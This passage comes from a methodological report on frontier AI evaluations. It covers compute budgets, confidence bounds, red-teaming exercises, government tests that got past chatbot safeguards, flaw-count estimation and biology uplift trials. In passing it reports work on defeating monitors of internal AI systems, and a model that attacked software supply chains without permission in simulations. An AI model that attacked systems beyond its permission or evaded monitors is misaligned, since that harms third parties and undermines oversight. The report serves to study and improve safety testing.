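Extra computing doesn't help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared typical published budgets with much larger ones on several public benchmarks:

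| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

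UK AISI suggests that computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it works. A model giving advice on a laboratory procedure can't test its advice this way, so the hacking results may not apply to biology.

Generous test conditions can also inflate a score. In one version of the experiment, McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was correct and let them keep trying. With this feedback, repeated tries added 25.2 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 9.3 without it. Feedback is reasonable in a hacking test because a hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, but someone following a model's laboratory advice has nobody to check each answer. The score is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve only if the attacker would have the same help.

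An evaluator can judge whether a token budget is large enough by checking whether the score is still rising when the budget runs out. McFadyen and colleagues divide the gain over the final doubling of the budget by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, to get the gain per tenfold increase. They count growth as weak if that rate is under one percentage point. If a score rose from 60% to 63% between 25 million and 50 million tokens, the rate would be about 10 points per tenfold increase, and the evaluator should raise the budget or report the 63% as incomplete. On UK AISI's short hacking tasks, all ten models they examined were still improving at 50 million tokens.

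Irregular suggests also looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose ten attempts at $10 each produce one success, ten at $20 produce five, and ten at $40 produce six. The cost per success falls from $100 to $40, then rises to about $67. An attacker trying to limit costs might therefore choose the middle budget. But a wealthy attacker may pay more for the sixth success, so an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should also test larger budgets.

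### What a run of failures can rule out

Even with a large budget, a model may fail every attempt by chance. Suppose it fails a task 20 times out of 20. If the attempts are independent and each has a chance *p* of success, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. The evaluator therefore can't rule out, with 95% confidence, that the model succeeds about once in seven attempts.

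| Attempts | 95% upper bound if all fail | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 23% |
| 10 | 26% | 40% |
| 20 | 14% | 64% |
| 50 | 6% | 92% |
| 299 | 1% | Almost 100% |

At a 5% success rate and $85 a run, a successful attack would cost $1,700 on average. An evaluator who made 20 attempts would have a 36% chance of never seeing one. Lowering the upper bound on the success rate to 1% would take 299 attempts and cost about $25,000. An evaluator could afford that for one important task, but it would be expensive for a whole suite.

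Evaluators can learn more from a small number of attempts by combining results across tasks. If a model fails all five attempts at each of eight expert tasks, the 40 failures put an upper bound of about 7% on its average success rate across those tasks. Its success rate on any one of them could still be much higher.

All these figures assume that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect another and no hidden fault affects several together. A broken tool could make all 20 attempts fail, and running 200 more would only repeat the fault. If the 20 attempts instead come in four groups of five, and a shared starting plan makes all the attempts within a group succeed or fail together, the evaluator has only four independent results, and the upper bound is 53%.

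Earlier attempts can also make later ones easier. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model using progress that another model had left behind on a target system. Evaluators can prevent this by starting each attempt on a fresh copy of the network. They should also vary the prompts and starting plans, and show that a person or a known solution can complete the task with the same tools.

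Successes are uncertain too. By the same kind of calculation, twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. The rise from three to six successes between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints could be due to chance, since a difference of at least three would appear about a quarter of the time if both had a true success rate of 45%. The later checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

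### When the score stops tracking ability

A test becomes saturated when models do so well that their scores no longer distinguish them. The warning signs are scores near 100% and very wide upper error margins. Mythos Preview completed all six of UK AISI's longest short tasks on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. With no cap, models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. It keeps the low cap to compare models over time, but acknowledges that this understates what they can do.

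Even harder tests can be beaten quickly. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the Astra models beat it the first time UK AISI tried them. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Evaluators therefore need the next test ready well before models beat the current one. They can still compare models that always succeed by time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor both had perfect scores on Zero Energy, but Astra solved it in little more than a third of the median time and for well under half the cost.

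Saturation is a particular problem for a developer that wants to show, before release, that its model is below a threshold. A perfect score on an easy test can show that the model has reached the test's level, but not how far beyond it the model could go.

If test material leaks into a model's training data, which is called contamination, the model can remember answers it could not have worked out. An evaluator might notice the model naming the flag in a capture-the-flag task before it has explored the system, or doing much better on public tasks than on private ones. The difference in scores is not conclusive, because the public tasks may be easier. Evaluators can check this by giving both sets to an older model trained before the public tasks appeared. If the older model does equally well on both and the new one does much better on the public set, leakage is the likely explanation.

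Private tasks help prevent a model from repeating answers from its training data, as do old tasks with the details changed. Recent material helps only if it is newer than that data. ExploitBench, a public test that the British and American institutes used on Kimi K3, contains 41 software flaws discovered after 2023, and the training data of a model trained in 2026 could include descriptions of many of them. The strongest protection is a task whose answer nobody knows. When GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software during Irregular's tests, it could not have been repeating a published solution.

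Scoring errors can raise or lower a model's score. A program that checks for an exact flag rarely passes a wrong answer, but it may reject a correct one over a formatting difference. Graders for written answers are less reliable. Suppose a grader passes 5% of bad answers and fails 10% of good ones. A model that never gives a good answer will score 5%, and one that gives a good answer 10% of the time will score 13.5%. When good answers are rare, a large share of the passes can be false even if the grader is fairly accurate.

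Evaluators can look for these errors in odd results, such as a task that a weak model solves but strong ones never do. They should read a sample of both passes and failures, because checking only surprising successes can lower the score but never raise it. When experts check a sample of the automatic grades, as the Network's guidance recommends, they should mark the attempts without seeing those grades. If the fault is in the test network, as with the head start on Zero Energy, it is best to repair it and rerun the test. Another 12 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would total about $2,000.

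### From a practice network to a defended one

A test with perfect scoring may still be easier than a real attack. The Last Ones has no defenders, no security software to stop the agent and no penalty for setting off an alarm. An agent can try hundreds of easily detected approaches that would get it removed from a well-run company's network within minutes. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

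An evaluator can estimate how much the absence of defenders matters by recording every action that would normally trigger an alert. If every successful attempt would have triggered one at step 4, reaching step 32 is poor evidence that the model could succeed against a company that monitors its network. A better test would run the same model on two copies of a network, one with active defenders and one without, to measure how much protection the defenders provide. UK AISI said in April that it planned to build ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

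Irregular's FrontierCyber test comes closer to real conditions in another way, by using current software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. One of Astra's attacks exploited a flaw in a common browser, but an important protection was switched off, so an attacker would need a second flaw to compromise an ordinary user's browser. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

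That is reassuring about the best-protected systems, but Irregular's difficulty ratings are predictions and were not always right. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated "hard" but 30% of those rated "medium". Some of the hardest challenges might be easier for the next model than their ratings suggest.

Practice networks can also make an attack look harder than it would be. A real attacker can help the agent when it gets stuck, or switch to another model, and doesn't need to break into any particular company. If an agent succeeds against only 1% of defended networks, an attacker who uses it on 1,000 of them can expect to get into ten.

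## Red-teaming by companies and governments

An automated test can find only the failures its designers thought to look for, so developers also use red teams to look for others. Outside testers of the speech features in OpenAI's GPT-4o found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. A benchmark of spoken questions could have marked those answers correct. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI then built a test for the problem.

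### Dangerous knowledge and safeguards

A red team can test whether a model has dangerous knowledge or whether its safeguards stop users from getting at it. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, treats these as separate evaluations with different purposes.

Testers looking for dangerous knowledge use a version of the model without safeguards, to find out what it could help someone do if nothing stopped them. Those testing the safeguards use the version customers get and check whether someone determined to misuse it could do so.

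Safeguards can keep customers from getting dangerous knowledge that a model has, so testers can't infer from refusals by the customers' version that the model lacks the knowledge, or from an unprotected model's dangerous answer that a customer could get one. A developer that plans to publish the weights should worry most about the knowledge, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards.

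### Setting up an exercise

The organiser first decides what the team should look for. Ahmad and colleagues suggest giving each area a starting question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" A specialist can begin with "Could it help a biology graduate work out why a virus culture failed?", while "Test the model on biology" is too broad. The company's staff usually set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results, and outside experts then add risks that the staff missed.

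Whom organisers recruit depends on the scope of the exercise. It makes sense to pair a virologist, who may give up after a few refusals, with someone skilled at getting round safeguards, who may obtain a long answer without noticing that it is nonsense. Organisers also have to look after the testers, who may spend days reading disturbing material. Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental health support. They also warn that early access can give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

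The terms of access determine which versions of a model the red team can use. An early version may be awkward to work with, and its safeguards may change before release, so developers often need more than one round of red-teaming.

Hours per tester is the best measure of testing time, because "six months of red-teaming" may mean a few evenings of work from each person. Testers who are short of time tend to collect failures they can demonstrate quickly and abandon leads that might take a week. The developer also needs time to fix what the testers find. If testing ends three days before a launch, everyone involved has a reason to play down serious flaws.

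Testers usually rate severity on a scale, such as low, medium and high, and should explain each rating. If a model accurately explains how to grow a dangerous bacterium, a microbiologist might rate the answer high because the steps would work, while a security official might rate it low because the same steps are in textbooks. Separate ratings for accuracy, availability elsewhere and possible harm would show that they agree about the answer but are judging it by different criteria, as long as each person rates it before seeing the other's view. The developer may still disagree with both, or find that no existing policy covers the case. It should record the testers' original ratings beside its own.

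Each flaw report should include the full conversation, the model version and settings, and how often the problem recurs. Testers should report serious flaws immediately rather than at the end of the exercise. People who find a serious flaw without having been invited to test the model may not know whom to tell. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind pointed out that a flaw in a model can affect every company that builds on it, and that there is no settled rule for whom to notify first. Other speakers called for legal protection for uninvited testers.

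Finally, the team tests the repaired model. The testers should repeat the original prompt and also try to get the same harmful result in other ways, because the repair may cover only the original wording. They should also check that the model still answers legitimate questions. They need to try each prompt enough times, because one that fails ten times in a row may still work occasionally.

### Three kinds of red team

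| | Specialists hired by a developer | Government team with classified knowledge | Large public exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to | Risks that take professional knowledge to recognise | Weapons and attacks whose details are secret | Everyday failures across many users and topics |
| Main weakness | The developer chooses the people and the terms | Outsiders can't check the findings | Dangerous material is unsuitable, and skill varies widely |
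| Time per person | Often tens of hours | Can extend over months | Sometimes under an hour |
| Who sees the details | Mostly the developer | Cleared officials and some company staff | Often the public, after a delay |

### The experts who tested GPT-4

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before its release. More than 50 took part, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023) reports that they each spent 10 to 40 hours on the work and that most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. Fifty people working those hours would put in 500 to 2,000 hours in total, and the upper figure is roughly one person's working year.

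The weapons testers compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines. The model sometimes saved several hours of research without losing accuracy, and it helped people without scientific training most. But its answers were often too vague to use or contained errors, especially when they were long. The cybersecurity testers found that it could explain some flaws in short programs but was poor at exploiting them.

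The system card reports that the testers could not get GPT-4 to engineer new biochemical substances, but Andrew White, a chemical engineer on the team, told Murgia that he had used it to suggest a new nerve agent. White had connected the model to outside sources of information, which may explain the difference. Suggesting a compound is also much easier than engineering one that works. Either way, a reader who saw only the negative finding would not know about White's account.

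The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. It found the model ineffective at this. But the centre could not fine-tune GPT-4 and had no access to the final version. The final version was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts, so the evidence was weakest for the model released to customers.

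The choice of testers also affected what the exercise found. OpenAI acknowledged that most of them had ties to English-speaking Western countries. Roya Pakzad tested the model in both English and Farsi and found more invented names, numbers and events in Farsi, which an English-speaking team could have missed.

The exercise changed the product. Lauren Kahn, who studied military uses, at first got unexpectedly detailed guidance on a cyberattack, but she saw the answers become much safer over the testing period.

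### The public exercise at DEF CON

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, tried to make eight language models misbehave. The non-profits Humane Intelligence and SeedAI ran the event with the convention's AI Village, and the White House backed it. Each participant had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 challenges, and seven judges scored the entries, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*.

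*Generative Red Team Challenge* gives the organisers' initial figures of 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations as successes, and the judges accepted 2,702 of these, or 42%, although the organisers' slide gives 45.39%.

ITPro Today reported that the chatbots were hard to push into breaking their rules but easy to push into factual errors. The participants' successful approaches were often hard to distinguish from normal use. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the organisers' warning that ordinary users may accidentally lead a model to a wrong answer by telling it what they expect to hear. A small team of professional attackers might not have learned this, because they would not have behaved like ordinary users.

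The numbers can't be read as failure rates because participants picked their own challenges. They held 2,350 conversations about extracting a hidden credit card number but only 191 about unequal treatment of minority and majority groups. The results also can't be used to rank the companies fairly, because the data didn't label answers by company, and some companies supplied a research model with little safety training while others supplied a product with extra protections. None of the challenges asked for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which would have been unsuitable for a crowded hall.

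The next year's challenge was closer to an audit. Participants had to find major flaws missing from the model's published description, or "model card", as a winner explained for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. This is more useful to a developer than a collection of strange conversations, because each accepted entry contradicts or completes something the developer has told its users.

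Public exercises have since become more professional. In 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran one on AI agents, with $171,800 in prizes and sponsors including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The American institute acted as a judge, as did UK AISI, which according to Gray Swan also helped to calibrate the automated judging and reviewed every appeal by hand. Appeals matter when there is money at stake, because participants will look for weaknesses in the judge as well as in the agents.

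### Government teams in 2025 and 2026

Company staff can't judge some answers because the information needed to check them is classified, so Anthropic asked the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, to test Claude. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the work began in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet, and that a pilot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in a top-secret environment before. After a year of red-teaming, they began developing safeguards together, and Anthropic promised to share the approach with other developers.

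This arrangement gives the testing the expertise it needs, but everyone else has to rely heavily on trust. The NNSA can't publish an answer to show that it was dangerous, so outside physicists can't check whether it was right.

Between May and August 2025, UK AISI tried to get past the protections against biological misuse in OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, models with no guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its safety monitors. Testers could then check what information the model could provide and which protection had failed. In July, UK AISI's American counterpart looked for software weaknesses in OpenAI's agent products so that the company could fix them.

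The American institute's newer agreements, from May 2026, also allow testing in classified settings. NIST reports that developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, and specialists from across the government can take part in the tests.

In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for the US Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok after their release. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that two of the four produced information for a car bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two produced information for attacks on the electrical grid. Getting the information took less than 12 hours in each case. The safeguards led to refusals, deleted answers and suspended accounts, but the investigators got past them using common techniques.

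GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. GAO's findings are strong evidence that the safeguards failed, because the companies had no chance to prepare and the investigators had no special access. They are weaker evidence about uplift, because the information was already available and GAO's estimate that the platforms saved weeks or months did not come from a controlled trial.

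British government red-teaming now covers more than harmful requests. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces general ways to get past the safeguards on even the best-defended systems. In July, it described attempts to defeat the monitors that companies use on their internal AI systems. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

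### Estimating how many flaws remain

If a red team finds a flaw that other people can reproduce, this proves that the version tested has that flaw. Finding no flaws proves much less, as with automated tests, because the team may have had too little time, the wrong specialists or a poor idea of how attackers behave.

Comparing the flaws found by two red teams can give a rough idea of how many both missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate the size of animal populations. Suppose team A finds 20 flaws and team B, working separately on the same version of a model, finds 15, and six are on both lists. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different flaws.

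Team B found 6 of team A's 20, or 30%. If team B was equally good at finding all the other flaws, its 15 are also about 30% of the total, so the total is about 50:

*estimated total = (20 × 15) ÷ 6 = 50*

About 21 flaws remain unseen. Even a clean result would prove little, because both teams can miss the same flaw. Team A found 6 of team B's 15 flaws, or 40%, so its chance of missing a given flaw was about 60%. Team B's was about 70%. If the model had only one flaw and these rates held, the chance that both teams would miss it would be 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%.

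The estimate of 50 depends heavily on the overlap.

| Flaws in common | Different flaws seen | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 100 | 68 |
| 6 | 29 | 50 | 21 |
| 10 | 25 | 30 | 5 |

Some of the variation is due to chance. If the model really had 80 flaws, two independent teams with these totals would have at least six flaws in common about one time in eight. The estimate also depends on what the teams count as the same flaw. If they treat two versions of one underlying problem as separate, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises.

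Shared methods make the estimate too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. Suppose there are really 100 flaws, and two independent teams would find three in common on average. If both teams start from the same list of prompts, they will tend to search the same places and may find six in common. The formula then gives 50, half the true number. Shared blind spots are worse because they can't be detected from the figures. If 50 flaws appear in English and another 30 appear only in other languages, two teams that test only in English may still get an estimate of 50, although the true total is 80.

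Real red teams probably share methods, because they read the same papers, hire from the same small group of specialists and often receive the same briefing from the developer. A developer should therefore treat the estimated number of flaws as a likely minimum, and choose a second team with a different background. Both teams should still test the same areas, because if one takes biology and the other hacking, they will find almost no flaws in common and the estimate will be far too high.

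The count also does not measure severity. Flaws that both teams find are likely to be easy to find, and the 21 they missed could include the worst. An organiser can estimate the number of severe flaws separately, but if one team found four, the other found three, and none were the same, the formula would require dividing by zero.

### Secrecy about the results

Developers and governments withhold not only dangerous details but also much that wouldn't help an attacker. The American testing centre published an assessment of Kimi K3 with its British counterpart in July 2026, but has since stopped publishing its research. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials said the centre's leaders had been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that politics could soften the centre's findings, while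 supporters hope its ties to the White House will bring it influence and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released its voluntary testing framework. GAO published its findings, but its results table calls the products Platforms A to D, so readers can't tell which company's product helped with which attack or check whether that company later fixed the problem.

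Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether a red-teaming exercise was serious or mostly for show. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) finds no consensus on how to define, structure or assess red-teaming, and mentions concerns that some of it does more for appearances than for safety. The statement "experts red-teamed the model" could describe forty hours of testing a version without safeguards or an afternoon of testing the finished product.

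Companies could answer much of this without endangering anyone. They could say which version of the model the testers had, how many hours they worked, what they were looking for, how many flaws they found at each level of severity and how many remained after retesting. If two teams took part, companies could also publish how many flaws each team found and how many were found by both, so that outsiders could estimate how many the teams had missed.

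## Trials of how much a model helps people

A red team can get a dangerous answer out of a model, but an uplift trial is needed to measure how much that answer would help someone.

A model's test score is a poor substitute for a trial with people, partly because people may not use the model as well as they could. If a model scores 80% on a set of questions, and novices score 50% with the internet and 60% with the internet and the model, the uplift is only 10 percentage points. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ran this comparison on eight sets of written biology tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

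### How a trial works

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week laboratory trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The researchers had to make most of the choices that any uplift trial involves.

The participants have to resemble the people in the threat model. Active Site recruited 153 adults, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant laboratory work. An independent statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. If participants had chosen their own group, the keenest AI users would probably have picked the group with the models, and nobody could have separated the models' effect from differences between the people in each group.

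The comparison group could use the internet, but Active Site blocked chatbots and AI search summaries, and participants could read online forums but not post questions. The other group had the same internet access plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that block dangerous answers. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before being assigned to a group, so that the course could not create a difference between the groups.

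The researchers chose harmless materials that would not produce anything dangerous when combined. Three core tasks represented the work of building a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself. Participants got a stocked laboratory and a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method themselves and pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones.

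Active Site decided in advance that its main outcome would be completion of all three core tasks. Two couriers collected and shuffled the samples, so the scientists who assessed them did not know which group each came from. The participants inevitably knew whether they had a chatbot, which may have affected how hard they tried.

The main analysis counted all 153 people in their original groups, including the 25 who left early or missed too many sessions. Dropping them could have biased the comparison if, for example, struggling participants were more likely to leave one group than the other.

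### The early trials and Anthropic's planning trial

The first trials were planning exercises on paper. RAND asked teams to plan a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists no significant uplift among 15 teams, with a p-value of 0.64. If the models had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap between the groups at least as large as the one observed 64% of the time.

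In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic tested Claude 3 that year with 30 people in three groups and also found no significant uplift.

Anthropic's 2025 trial of the Claude 4 models had a different result. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times the internet group's score. Every plan still contained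 critical failures.

Anthropic had decided that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that uplift of five times or more would add significant risk. The group using Claude could not have reached the upper threshold, because the internet group scored 25% and even a perfect plan would score only four times as high. Ratios have this weakness in general, since they depend heavily on how well the comparison group does. Anthropic also had an alternative upper threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that meant a gain of 80 percentage points, it was impossible too, because the largest possible gain was 75.

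Few developers were running such trials. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credits only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with running them, though it apparently doesn't count OpenAI's 2024 trial.

### What happened in the laboratory

Two pilots preceded Active Site's trial, both far too small to support firm conclusions. In 2024 Anthropic had eight people carry out basic laboratory procedures, with or without Claude. It saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein.

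Active Site's trial was much larger. The success rates below come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* and from Hong and colleagues.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extra task) | 7% | 10% |
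| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

On the main outcome, shown in the bottom row, five of the 76 people with only the internet succeeded, as did four of the 77 with models. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the model group's success rate to the internet-only group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting novices' success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

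The clearest sign of help was in growing cells, where the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, Hong and colleagues found that 80% of the model group succeeded, against 63% of the others, a significant difference (p = 0.025). This evidence is weaker than it looks because they tested only for improvement, which roughly halves the p-value, and did not adjust for testing several tasks.

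The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they chose only after the main results proved too sparse. They estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. So AI probably helped somewhat, but most of these novices still couldn't finish the work.

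### How many people a trial needs

A null result means little until one knows how large an effect the trial could have detected. Suppose 10% of novices succeed at a task with the internet and 20% succeed with a model. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. For success rates *p₁* and *p₂*, a standard approximation is:

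*people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate. The formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or about 196, so the trial needs roughly 200 people in each group.

| Success with the internet | Success with the model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 46 |
| 10% | 30% | 59 |
| 10% | 20% | 196 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 318 |
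| 50% | 60% | 385 |

Active Site had about 77 people per group. That was enough to detect the rise in success rate it had planned for, from 18.8% to 40.4%, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than its pilot work had suggested, and the internet group's success rate was 6.6%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, from that baseline, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (to a rate of about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17.5%).

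The trial is therefore decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what novices could do. But it can't rule out that the models doubled novices' success rate, which a government might well consider unacceptable.

The early trials compared average scores, so how small a benefit they could detect depends on how widely scores vary within a group. Even if RAND's 15 teams were split almost evenly, its trial could reliably detect only a benefit of about 1.5 standard deviations, enough to lift an average team above about 93% of the comparison teams. OpenAI's trial, with 25 biologists in each group, could detect a benefit of about 0.8 standard deviations, enough to lift an average biologist above 79% of the comparison group. Each trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

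A small trial can detect a very large effect. Anthropic reported its 2025 scores as 25% and 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. If those 13 points are standard deviations, the groups differed by almost three standard deviations, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the uplift is much less certain. With nine people per group, the 95% interval around the uplift estimate of 2.53 would run from roughly 1.7 to 3.7, well above the 2.8 threshold. Anthropic was right to treat a result just below that threshold as too close to rule out danger.

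### Why paper and laboratory give different answers

Part of the difference comes from scoring. Graders give a written plan credit for each correct part, so a plan can score 63% and still contain a mistake that would stop the attack. In the laboratory, a participant who got everything right except the last step counted as a failure. When Hong and colleagues gave credit for partial progress, they also found signs that the models helped.

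Some knowledge is also hard to put into words, such as what healthy cells look like. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

But a lack of manual skill doesn't explain everything. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports on an analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks by RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio. It looks at the DNA task, which begins with choosing the right fragments from a list. That takes no manual skill, and a model should be good at it.

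The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly. Only 12 went on to make the right product, which suggested that most had failed at the lab work. But many of the 56 had ordered several fragments and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 people had both the right fragments and a suitable method, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, which a novice could not easily recognise.

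The 41% may overstate how well novices in general would do, since people who chose correctly were perhaps more able to begin with. Still, it fits with Anthropic's pilot, where everyone did well, and with the internet group's 55% success at growing cells, which was much higher than the researchers had expected. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, better models could remove that part. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and answer badly written questions better. The team expects that future trials could show more uplift, but only another trial can show whether novices would finish the work.

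People who think the danger is exaggerated tend to cite the laboratory trial, because it involved real work over eight weeks. Those who are more worried tend to cite the written trials, where the gains were large and the newer models did better. Each trial covers a different part of the question. In the invented attack described earlier, half the groups got through planning without help, so even perfect plans could at most double overall success. The laboratory trial left out planning, obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, all of which a model might make easier.

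Neither trial tested people who already have training, who need less help to become dangerous. Anthropic has since tested such people. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a trial on writing virology protocols and another on planning a catastrophic biological scenario. In the protocol trial, participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The drop in errors is a warning sign, but the tasks were again only written, and one critical failure can be enough to ruin an actual attempt.

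By June 2026, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant uplift to well-resourced attackers. A laboratory trial to test that judgement would be harder to run than a trial with novices, because trained biologists are difficult to recruit in large numbers, success is harder to define when the task is to invent something new, and the work needs stricter oversight.

### Cost, ethics and timing

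Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped lead the trial, notes that leading biology benchmarks have comparable costs, and puts one at $0.4 million and another at $2.9 million. It considers skilled staff the scarcer resource, since four people worked on the trial for more than a year. At the same cost per participant, a trial large enough to detect a doubling from 6.6% would cost about $8 million. The actual cost would probably be lower because many costs are fixed.

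An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the research. Participants gave informed consent, had safety training and could withdraw and still be paid for the time they had worked. An advisory board that included biosecurity and national-security experts considered whether the results were safe to publish. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies whose models were tested, helped fund the study and had a seat on that board. Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design. The blinded assessment and published analysis plan also give outsiders some reason to believe the result despite the Forum's involvement.

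How well participants use the model is harder to control. Some barely used the models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, but those in difficulty may have asked more questions, so this doesn't prove that practice is useless. A determined attacker could spend months learning to use a model well, or recruit someone who already does, but would not have a stocked laboratory and safety officers. METR doesn't know whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate the help a model would give in practice.

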